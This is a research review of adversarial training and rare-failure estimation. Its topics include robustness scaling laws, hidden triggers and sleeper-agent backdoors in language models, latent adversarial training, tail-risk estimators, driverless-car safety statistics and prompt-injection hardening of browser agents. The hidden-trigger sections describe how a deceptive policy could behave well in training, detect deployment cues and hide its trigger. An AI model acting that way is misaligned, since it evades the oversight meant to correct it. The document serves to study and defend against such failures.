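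The training procedure is a more serious problem. Smaller models went through more rounds of training, and the search in those rounds grew stronger more slowly. This probably made small models appear to need more compute to defend than they do, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but fitting only those four gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

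Extrapolating to much larger models is also risky. Canale proves that if the total compute required is a sum of several power laws, a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the compute needed for large ones. Suppose fixing one kind of failure takes $100 N^{0.4}$ units of compute and fixing another takes $N^{1.2}$, where $N$ is model size relative to the smallest model. The second kind accounts for 1% of the total for the smallest model and about 72% for a model 1,000 times larger. The Pythia data show a slight upward bend of this sort, but it is not quite statistically significant.

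All these exponents come from training against a strong adversary. Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers against a weak one, random strings, which takes less computation per round, in some cases for 250 rounds. Canale tested those classifiers with the strong attack, and no version of any size met the same 10% target on any task. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. More rounds might have helped, but the data don't show how many it would take to reach the target.

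### Scaling results for image classifiers

Earlier studies of image classifiers, from 2023 and 2024, were more discouraging, but their results are best read as history. They use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and attacks that are allowed to change every pixel slightly.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 classifiers for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* and found that accuracy under attack grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%, and reaching 66% would take about 14,000 times the original compute.

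This exponent is not comparable with Canale's 0.60, which describes how much compute a fixed target requires as the model grows. The image exponent describes how much accuracy improves as compute grows, so a high value is better, whereas a low value is better for Canale's.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) improved accuracy under attack by balancing model size against the amount and quality of training data. Their best classifier, trained on 300 million synthetic images, was 74% accurate, three points above the previous record. Training it took more than $10^{21}$ operations. They estimated that human-level accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

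Their scaling law also levels off at about 90%, however much compute is used. People who looked at the attacked images reached a similar limit, because in about 10% of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the apparent failure was therefore a fault in the test, which still treated the original label as correct. Redwood had a related difficulty with its borderline injuries. When an adversary pushes examples to the edge of a category, the oracle's errors can limit measured robustness.

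The text classifiers may have done so much better partly because their adversaries could only add a short string to the text, while the image attacks could alter the whole picture.

Size also seems to help image models that have had no adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on altered images, including ones overlaid with patterns. On average, the attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. They also trained three copies of one older network on the overlaid patterns. The copies could then handle patterns with new shapes but not new colours, much as the text classifiers handled some new string positions and not others.

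### Models that write

Classifiers give one of a few fixed answers, whereas most current language models write free text. Howe and colleagues included one test on free text, in which an attack succeeded if a Qwen2.5 model answered a harmful question that it had previously refused. Each increase in model size improved resistance to the attack. These models had already received safety training, so the result fits the finding that larger models learn more from each example.

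*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. For one type of attack, reaching that rate against a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 times as much compute as against one with 0.5 billion. Most of that increase comes from running the larger model, which has 14 times as many parameters. For another type of attack, which uses less compute, the increase was only 2.8-fold. An attacker can choose the second type, so the smaller figure is more relevant to a defender.

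Canale also ran new experiments on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, using the same corrective training, without an adversary, for every size. The experiments included a deliberately planted behaviour. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size, with an exponent of −0.05. For risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, the exponent was 0.48, though the growth was steeper among the larger models. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, it was 0.89, too close to 1 for a firm conclusion. The exponent evidently depends on the safety problem, so the 0.60 for resisting inserted strings is a poor guide to other problems.

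*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that models that handle both images and text can become more robust by using more computation when they answer, if their training has prepared them to apply security rules while answering. The paper also warns that adversarial training can harm performance on other data, and suggests reserving it mainly for security applications. Most of the models tested were small.

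### From classifiers to agents

A classifier is a policy whose episodes last one step, so an error cannot affect what it sees next. An agent's mistakes can accumulate, as they did for the walking robots with false sensor readings. If mistakes are independent, an agent that is 99.9% reliable at each step will make at least one mistake in about 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

Searching for failures also takes more work with an agent. If an episode consists of 100 calls to a model of the same size, each agent evaluation takes about 100 times as much computation as one classification of a text of similar length. Canale's exponent might still hold for agents, but the constant factor would be much larger. Episodes are harder to judge as well, because someone may have to read a long record of actions.

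Redwood's strict threshold would not always work for an agent either. A story generator can discard half its sentences and try again, but a car in moving traffic has no harmless fallback.

Some of the lessons probably carry over to agents. The failure of training against random strings doesn't seem specific to classifiers, and KataGo's defences also worked against familiar adversaries but failed against new ones. Classifiers are also useful themselves, since developers can use them to screen what an agent reads and writes. The evidence is weakest for malign failures. Misreading a spam message with a strange ending requires no competence and serves no goal, so these experiments provide very little evidence about a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

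## Hidden triggers: failures that search may be unable to produce

An adversary with enough agent evaluations can place cheese in an unusual spot or find a new way to surround KataGo's stones. But a policy could also have a failure that depends on an input nobody can construct. More evaluations would not reveal that failure, even if the adversary knew exactly which input to look for.

### Easy to recognise, infeasible to construct

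Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number with two prime factors. Anyone given the primes can check them with one multiplication, but nobody had published them when he proposed the example. Suppose a policy behaves well unless those primes appear in its input. An adversary could understand this policy completely and still be unable to make it fail, because a random guess at a factor would succeed less than once in $10^{300}$ tries. If someone later publishes the factors, the policy may encounter them in deployment and fail.

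*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) extends the argument to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A policy trained on web text could treat a date later than any in its training data as a sign that it has been deployed. An adversary can type a later date, but a more cautious policy could wait for stronger evidence, such as a document with a digital signature that the adversary can't forge.

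Random testing is misleading here. The policy that fails only when it sees the factors would pass a test of $3/\epsilon$ episodes for any practical $\epsilon$, because its failure probability on the test distribution is almost exactly zero. That probability is no longer relevant once the factors are public. Christiano also worries that each new failure will take twice as long to find as the last. In that case a larger search could still find a few more failures, whereas a larger search for the factors would almost certainly find nothing.

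There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a policy that looks for prime factors. Hubinger is concerned about a *deceptive* policy, one that behaves well in training because it is being trained but would pursue something else in deployment. Such a policy would have a reason to look for any reliable difference between training and deployment, and the factors are an extreme case. Hubinger says it is complicated to explain why training would produce such a policy, so the argument shows what search could miss but not how likely the failure is.

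### Replies to the argument

Christiano's own reply relies on his claim that a malign failure must use abilities exercised in training. The policy in his example has to check every input for the factors, including training inputs, or it would not notice them when they arrived. The check finds nothing during training, but it still runs, so someone who could read the network's computations might see it without ever producing the factors.

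He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens test only behaviour, they may conclude that humans always solve any problem they are given. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance to escape.

The reply depends on tools that can find the check. Shah doubted that such tools could be guaranteed to show every possible failure in a form people understand. Deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is also very hard in general, so a check in an unfamiliar form could be difficult to recognise. Christiano warns that many rounds of training against whatever the tools reveal could remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thinks developers who are unsure of their tools should treat any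 potentially catastrophic failure they find as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives another reason for hope. A good enough estimate of a policy's chance of catastrophe during testing could distinguish a deceptive policy from a benign one, even if the deceptive policy is extremely good at recognising tests. Such a policy will probably still make a mistake occasionally, which gives it a tiny chance of catastrophe during testing. A benign policy's chance is far lower, because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident. This works best for policies that guess whether they are being tested from many weak clues, because a policy that waits for a mathematical proof is much less likely to make a mistake.

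Developers could also try to remove every detectable difference between training and deployment. The policy would then have nothing to condition on, although it could still misbehave at random. Hubinger models this with $n$ training steps, all acceptable, followed by $m$ deployment steps. If the chance of misbehaviour is the same at every step, and every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in deployment is

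$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million clean training steps, the risk of failure is about 1% over 10,000 deployment steps and about 50% over a million. The risk would be almost the same, $m/(n+m)$, for a deceptive policy that chose its rate of misbehaviour to maximise its chance of passing training and then misbehaving. The result is useful only when deployment is much shorter than training, and Hubinger doubts that developers can make training and deployment indistinguishable. Publication of the factors, for example, would distinguish them, and nobody could have prevented it.

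### Describing an input instead of producing it

*Relaxed adversarial training* makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe an input that causes a failure instead of producing one. Christiano calls this description a *pseudo-input*. For example, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid pseudo-input, and the adversary can write it without factoring the number.

Some descriptions would make the task impossible for the policy. For example, Christiano's framework excludes "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", because that description assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal. The permitted descriptions have to be broad enough for the adversary to find any real failure, but narrow enough for a good policy to pass.

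Hubinger replaces this strict division with probabilities. Let $\alpha$ be a description, $x$ an input met in deployment and $U$ the event that the policy acts unacceptably. The overall risk is approximately

$$P(U) \approx \max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha(x))\; P(U \mid \alpha(x))$$

Training then has four steps:

1. The adversary proposes a description.
2. An overseer estimates how likely a matching input is to occur in deployment.
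3. The overseer examines the policy and estimates how likely it is to act unacceptably on such an input.
4. Training penalises the policy according to the product of the two estimates.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the policy will encounter the factors during deployment, and a 90% chance that it would misbehave if it did. The penalty is then based on the product, a 27% risk, even though nobody knows the factors. If no real input can satisfy a description, the overseer should put the chance of encountering one near zero, so the description should have little effect.

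"Unacceptable" here covers only behaviour that must never occur. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. The aim is limited to ruling out unacceptable behaviour because requiring the policy to do well everywhere might make training much harder.

### What a guarantee would require

The overseer in this scheme is an amplified version of the policy, such as a person who can consult it. This is circular, because a deceptive policy could mislead the person it is helping. Hubinger suggests keeping people closely involved, at least at first, and using an older, trusted version of the policy to check the newer one. The older version would have to catch any problem before the newer one became able to deceive it.

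Even with an honest overseer, a guarantee needs all of the following:

- When the overseer judges the risk to be below some limit, the true risk must be below it too.
- If the true risk is above the limit, some description must exist that would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary must be able to find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training must be able to find a useful policy that the overseer can confidently judge to be safe.

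Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical. An overseer who can't understand a network should remain uncertain about it, which is enough reason to reject a dangerous policy but would also lead the overseer to reject a safe one that is just as hard to understand. The scheme therefore needs networks that perform well and are transparent enough for someone to work out how they would behave on inputs nobody can supply. Hubinger thinks the approach has little chance of working without a way to build such networks.

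Relaxed adversarial training removes the need to factor a large number, but it leaves the overseer with a very difficult judgement. If the overseer could already make that judgement reliably, the adversary would contribute less. Hubinger thinks it would still help, because it can present its case in a form that is easy to check, and its own reward gives it an additional incentive to learn where the policy is weak.

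### Changing the network's internal activations

*Latent adversarial training* is a form of relaxed adversarial training that researchers can already run. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. The adversary changes some of these numbers instead of the input.

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes this method with hidden triggers in mind. It calls the policy the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. A policy that behaves badly only when given the factors may contain an internal switch that turns on the bad behaviour. The Surgeon can flip that switch without finding the factors, and training can then teach the Agent to behave well anyway. Jermyn compares the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts, which the Agent has to learn not to act on.

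Casper and colleagues write the objective as a small change to the usual one for adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \eta}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

The first part of the network, $f_\theta$, turns input $x_i$ into activations, and the second part, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into an output. The loss $\ell$ compares this output with the desired one, $y_i$. The adversary adds $\delta_i$ to the activations, and $\eta$ limits the size of $\delta_i$. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary would add $\delta_i$ to $x_i$ instead.

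A Surgeon that could change the final layer freely could make any language model write any word. Jermyn therefore suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that such a cap could bring the original problem back. Suppose one activation is normally near zero but very large when the input contains the factors. If the Surgeon can make only small changes, it can't make this activation large directly. It would have to find a combination of small changes in earlier layers that had the same effect, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested capping the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones.

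Another commenter asked whether the training might push a policy to make its internal switches harder to find. Jermyn agreed that it might, and also thought the method would fail once a policy had become robustly deceptive, so it would have to be used from the start of training, while any switch was still simple. The adversary may also force training to correct failures that could never have happened, because many combinations of activations can't arise from any real input.

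### How much less the search costs

Searching over text is slow because words are discrete. An adversary can't adjust a word slightly to make it more harmful, so it has to try many replacements. Activations are continuous, so an adversary can find a harmful change in a few gradient steps.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared their method with R2D2, which searches for harmful strings of text throughout training. Their adversary is *targeted*: it searches for changes that make the model produce a particular kind of harmful answer, rather than just any bad answer. Both methods started from a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters.

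R2D2 used 6,558 times as many passes through the network as simple training to refuse harmful requests, while the latent method used 9 times as many. The latent method therefore used about 730 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. GPU-hours are probably the better guide to the computing resources needed, because the count of passes ignores how many a computer can run in parallel. The model trained with the latent method did at least as well as the R2D2 model on all but one of the measures of robustness and ordinary performance.

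Most of this saving probably came from avoiding the text search, not from attacking deep layers. A simpler method that changed only the numbers representing the input words also used 9 times as many passes as refusal training. Adding attacks on four deeper layers improved average robustness with nearly the same amount of computation.

The table shows attack success rates for a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The latent method here includes refusal training and attacks on both the word representations and the deeper layers.

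| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With latent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| String found by AutoPrompt search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| String found by a second gradient-guided search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example exchanges plus a searched string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

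None of these attacks changes the model's activations directly, so the training carried over to attacks of a different kind. It generalised better than KataGo's training did against new adversaries, but the attacks used known methods, and an attacker who studied this defence might do better. The researchers still found prompts that got past it. The model scored 61.3% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 63.9% after refusal training alone.

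Casper and colleagues had earlier tested an *untargeted* adversary, which only tries to increase the model's loss. They measured how well this latent method and standard adversarial training each combined robustness with ordinary performance. On photographs, the latent method's improvement was 68% greater against 18 kinds of attack that it had not trained on. On Redwood's injury-detection task, its improvement was only 1.1% greater against attacks written by people. They also found the latent method less predictable and more work to set up, because its results depended on which layer the adversary changed.

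### Tests with planted behaviours

Nobody knows whether a given model has a hidden trigger of its own, so researchers plant one and test whether safety training removes it. The training usually doesn't include the trigger, but the researchers know it and can check afterwards whether it still works.

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Canale and to Sheshadri and colleagues, adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour and could teach a model to hide its trigger. The planted behaviours were most persistent in the largest models.

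The adversary may find prompts that resemble the trigger closely enough to set off the behaviour. Training then penalises the model on those prompts, and the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the behaviour or by recognising the true trigger more precisely. In the second case, the adversary finds fewer failures each round, which looks like progress, but the true trigger still sets off the behaviour.

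Canale compared defenders who knew the trigger for a planted behaviour, a fixed hostile reply, with defenders who didn't, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every size to reduce the reply to at most 10% of triggered prompts. Defenders who didn't know the trigger trained the models on harmless prompts without it. After 4,096 examples, at least 16 times as many, the behaviour persisted at four of the five sizes, and the two largest models still produced it on most triggered prompts.

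The blind defenders had no adversary, so this experiment doesn't show what a search would have achieved. The planted behaviour was also in a part of the network that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it unusually persistent. But when the trigger was known, removing the behaviour took very little training at any size, so most of the difficulty was in finding the trigger.

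Latent adversarial training has produced the most encouraging contrary result. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models, in which another team had planted hidden triggers, to prefer harmless answers. They had only a rough idea of the harmful behaviour and did not know the triggers. A separate model then scored the answers for safety.

In one of the five models, the score with the trigger present started at −12.9. Ordinary training raised it to −8.7, while adding the latent adversary raised it to 2.7. In the least successful case, the score started at −4.6 and reached −4.3 with ordinary training and 0.0 with the adversary. Without the trigger, the models trained with the latent adversary scored roughly 3 to 4, so the trigger still had some effect, especially in the weakest case. Approximate triggers that a separate team had reconstructed raised the weakest result only to 0.7.

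Sheshadri and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Their defenders knew roughly what behaviour to look for, whereas a deceptive policy might hide behaviour nobody had thought of. All five triggers were also short phrases that anyone could type. The experiment shows that a latent adversary can weaken a trigger without finding it, as the factoring example requires, but not that this would work on a policy that had developed its own way of recognising deployment.

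Results with an untargeted adversary are more mixed. In Casper and colleagues' image experiment, the latent method's improvement over ordinary adversarial training was 68% greater for triggers that were added patches, but only 1.5% greater for triggers that were ordinary features of a photograph. These features are probably closer to what a policy might learn to rely on by itself.

They also planted the same eight triggers in a language model and tried to remove them using two datasets. The latent method did better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with the other. Under some settings, both methods strengthened the planted behaviour, as did random changes to the activations. A developer who didn't know the trigger could not directly tell which of these outcomes had occurred.

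Even successful training may suppress an ability without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues used several methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained it repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance for methods without a latent adversary and 59.9% for methods with one.

### Estimating the risk from a model's internals

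The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding a catastrophic input. A red team (people or programs that look for failures) would define a broad distribution of inputs that gives catastrophic ones at least a tiny probability, instead of supplying particular inputs as it usually does. Researchers would then use the network's internal structure to estimate the probability that an input from this distribution causes a catastrophe.

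In the center's example, an AI system suggests engineering projects, and a detector flags a suggestion as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If an internal feature corresponds to each of these and is active on 1 input in 100, the estimated probability is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

No feasible number of random tests could measure a probability this low. But the calculation assumes the features are independent. If all 20 were always active together, the true probability would be 1 in 100, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of $10^{38}$. A useful method has to account for such correlations.

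One version of the method works through the network layer by layer. It starts with a simple description of the input distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. It calculates how the first layer changes that distribution, approximates the result with another bell curve, and repeats this up to the catastrophe detector. The final layer gives the estimated probability of catastrophe. An adversary could then search for the input distribution with the highest estimate, and the policy could be trained to lower that estimate.

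The approximation at each layer can lose information needed to predict a catastrophe. For example, a feature that represents lethality might be almost useless for describing ordinary activations but essential for that prediction. The center says that how to choose a measure that would preserve such features is a major open question.

### Low-probability estimation against sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested simpler methods on a problem where they could find the true answers. They estimated how often three small language models, with one, two and four layers, would output a particular *token* (a word or word fragment) next, given random text from eight distributions. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

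The researchers measured these probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, random sampling would have about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output even once.

They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searched for inputs that made the target token more likely.
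- *Activation extrapolation* recorded activations on ordinary inputs and used them to estimate the chance of activations it had never seen.

The main extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, the same as the number of inputs used to find the true answers. The method treats the two parts as independent, but the split only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

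Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. If it can't, its estimate will probably be zero. Training a model to lower that estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training, and it likewise misses failures that the search can't trigger.

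Wu and Hilton also helped every method by adjusting its estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. They did this because some estimates were exactly zero, and the scoring rule is undefined at zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this adjustment with a scoring rule that gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty.

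They also introduce a new estimator that works on activations and divides one very rare event into a series of less rare ones:

1. Fit a probability distribution to activations recorded on ordinary inputs.
2. Draw many activations from it and score each by how close it comes to producing the target token.
3. Discard those with the lowest scores, copy the survivors, and move the copies slightly while keeping them plausible under the fitted distribution.
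4. Repeat until the survivors produce the target token, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If one activation in ten survives each round, the estimated probability of surviving nine rounds is one in a billion. This estimate can be badly wrong if the fitted distribution doesn't match the model's real activations.

The new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. On the two-layer model, the two were nearly tied. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method could do better when underestimates counted for more, because it tends to guess too high. Under their original scoring rule, the penalty for estimating a true probability $p$ as $q$ is

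$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The penalty is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. A developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, provided that false alarms don't cause too much trouble.

These experiments are far from estimating whether an agent will cause a catastrophe. The models have at most four layers, the inputs are random strings of tokens, and the rare event is a single token. The estimators also learn from activations on ordinary inputs, which is a serious weakness when the trigger is hidden. If an internal feature responds only to the factors of RSA-2048, it will be inactive in every recording, and a distribution fitted to those recordings will give almost no sign that it could become active. The Alignment Research Center's layer-by-layer approach might detect such a feature because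 it also uses the network's weights, but it had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments when the center described it.

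## Deployed systems: road vehicles and language-model agents

The searches described so far took place in simulators, games and test sets, where researchers decided which situations could occur. Real use shows how often each situation arises and produces situations that nobody thought to test. Even a developer who tests mainly in simulation needs to know these frequencies, because importance sampling weights each failure by how common its situation is. If icy roads are twice as common as the developer assumes, every crash on ice gets half the weight it should.

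Deployment data can't show how a policy would have performed without adversarial training. A car company can count its crashes, but it has no second fleet that drove the same streets with a policy that lacked that training. The usual comparison with human drivers measures the safety of the whole system rather than the contribution of any one part of its training.

### How many miles a demonstration takes

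RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates how much driving it would take to show that a driverless car is safe. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. By the $3/\epsilon$ rule, a developer would have to drive the car 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years.

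Showing that a car is slightly safer than people takes much more driving, because the developer has to tell two similar rates apart. If people cause $\lambda$ deaths per mile and the car's rate is lower by a fraction $d$, a standard approximation gives the miles needed for an even chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence:

$$M \approx \frac{1-d}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1.645}{d}\right)^2$$

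Demonstrating that a car is 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles of test driving, and demonstrating that it is 5% safer would take about 94 billion. In *Driving to Safety*, the full RAND study, Kalra and Paddock put the upper end of the range at hundreds of billions of miles and concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

No developer had driven close to these distances at the time. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that the most any had logged was about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety.

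### Crashes over 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven about 200 times that distance. It lists about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first two columns of figures below are Waymo's, and the other two are calculated from them by division.

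| Kind of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because it rests on about three crashes. With so few, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance. That puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%, before allowing for any error in the estimate for human drivers.

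Waymo's total of 271 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but reaching that figure would not complete RAND's test. The test requires a single unchanged policy to drive the full distance without a fatality, and Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software. At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths, so the record provides much weaker evidence about fatalities than about injuries.

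Independent evidence also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, which examined 736 public-road crashes that happened while automated driving was switched on. Developers report many minor bumps that a human driver would never report to the police, so the researchers kept only the crashes serious enough to be comparable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 22% qualified. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles, a lower rate than for people.

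None of these figures isolates the effect of adversarial training. To measure it, Waymo would have to run two fleets with different amounts of adversarial training. Suppose the fleet with less had twice as many crashes over the same mileage. Detecting this with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 68 crashes across both fleets. If only serious crashes counted, and the safer fleet had them at Waymo's current rate, each fleet would have to drive about 2 billion miles. Counting every crash with an injury would reduce this to about 33 million miles each, which is feasible. But a company would have no good reason to deploy a policy it expected to be twice as dangerous.

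### Accelerated testing

Nearly all driving is uneventful, so a test that reproduces ordinary traffic mostly covers situations any competent policy can handle. Accelerated testing makes dangerous encounters more common and corrects for this with importance sampling. But a crash usually depends on a sequence of actions by several vehicles. If a tester makes every action slightly more aggressive, the importance weights multiply over hundreds of time steps, and the resulting estimate varies too much to be usable.

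Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to act as adversaries only at critical moments. Otherwise, those vehicles follow a statistical model of ordinary driving. The researchers cut uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones, so the adversary learned only from steps that affected whether a crash happened. Altering fewer actions also leaves fewer importance weights to multiply. They tested a real automated car on closed tracks with simulated traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

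A speed-up of that size would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the result would be only as accurate as the model of ordinary driving. If human drivers cut in more often than the model predicts, the estimated crash rate will be wrong by a corresponding amount. If the model has no fallen ladders or flooded roads, the test won't measure how the car handles them. The 2016 approach, counting miles, is extremely slow, but every hazard on the route can occur at its true frequency.

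Researchers now use the dangerous situations for training as well as testing, as in the Michigan study of near misses and the work of He, Tian and colleagues. This makes independent road data more valuable, because a gap in the traffic model can affect both.

### Hostile instructions in web pages and files

An agent that reads web pages, emails and files for a user may come across instructions that someone has planted to misuse it. Developers call this *prompt injection*. Adversarial training is convenient here because a program can write the hostile text, run the agent in a copy of its working environment and check whether the agent obeyed.

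*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a loop for an agent that operates a web browser. The adversary is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It can try an attack in a simulator, study a record of the agent's actions, and revise the attack before submitting it. When the adversary finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it and releases the new version. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. It published no attack success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

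Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) describes training Claude models by rewarding them for refusing hostile instructions in simulated web pages. An adaptive adversary given 100 attempts at each scenario succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. That model also had other safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Anthropic considered 1% a meaningful risk. If each hostile page independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who planted 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

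The most discouraging results come from tests against new adversaries. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, some of which relied on training. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise found that defences that did well against fixed attacks did worse once the adversary adapted. KataGo's defences failed in the same way. Both language-model studies are from 2025 and tested models that developers have since replaced, so the rates may be quite different for current agents.

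### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer who can't test millions of uses may still be able to predict how a model would behave in them. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A developer learns very little about this probability from a single safe answer. A model could refuse two queries whose elicitation probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a trillion, and that difference matters a great deal for a forecast.

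The method works as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred or a thousand queries from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each. If the behaviour is one particular answer, the model's own word probabilities give this in a single pass. Otherwise, the developer has to sample many answers.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to how they rise towards the top of the ranking.
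4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The curve is

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and the curve multiplies it by the same two-thirds for every further tenfold increase in $n$. The predicted probability for the worst query in 10,000 is about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%. For the worst in 100,000 it is 1.7%, and for the worst in a million 6.5%. The test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no bad answers.

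A developer can also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and the model answers each query once, this chance is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

It can be high even if no query is dangerous individually.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. The figure was 72% over a wider range of test sizes, including tests of only 100 queries.

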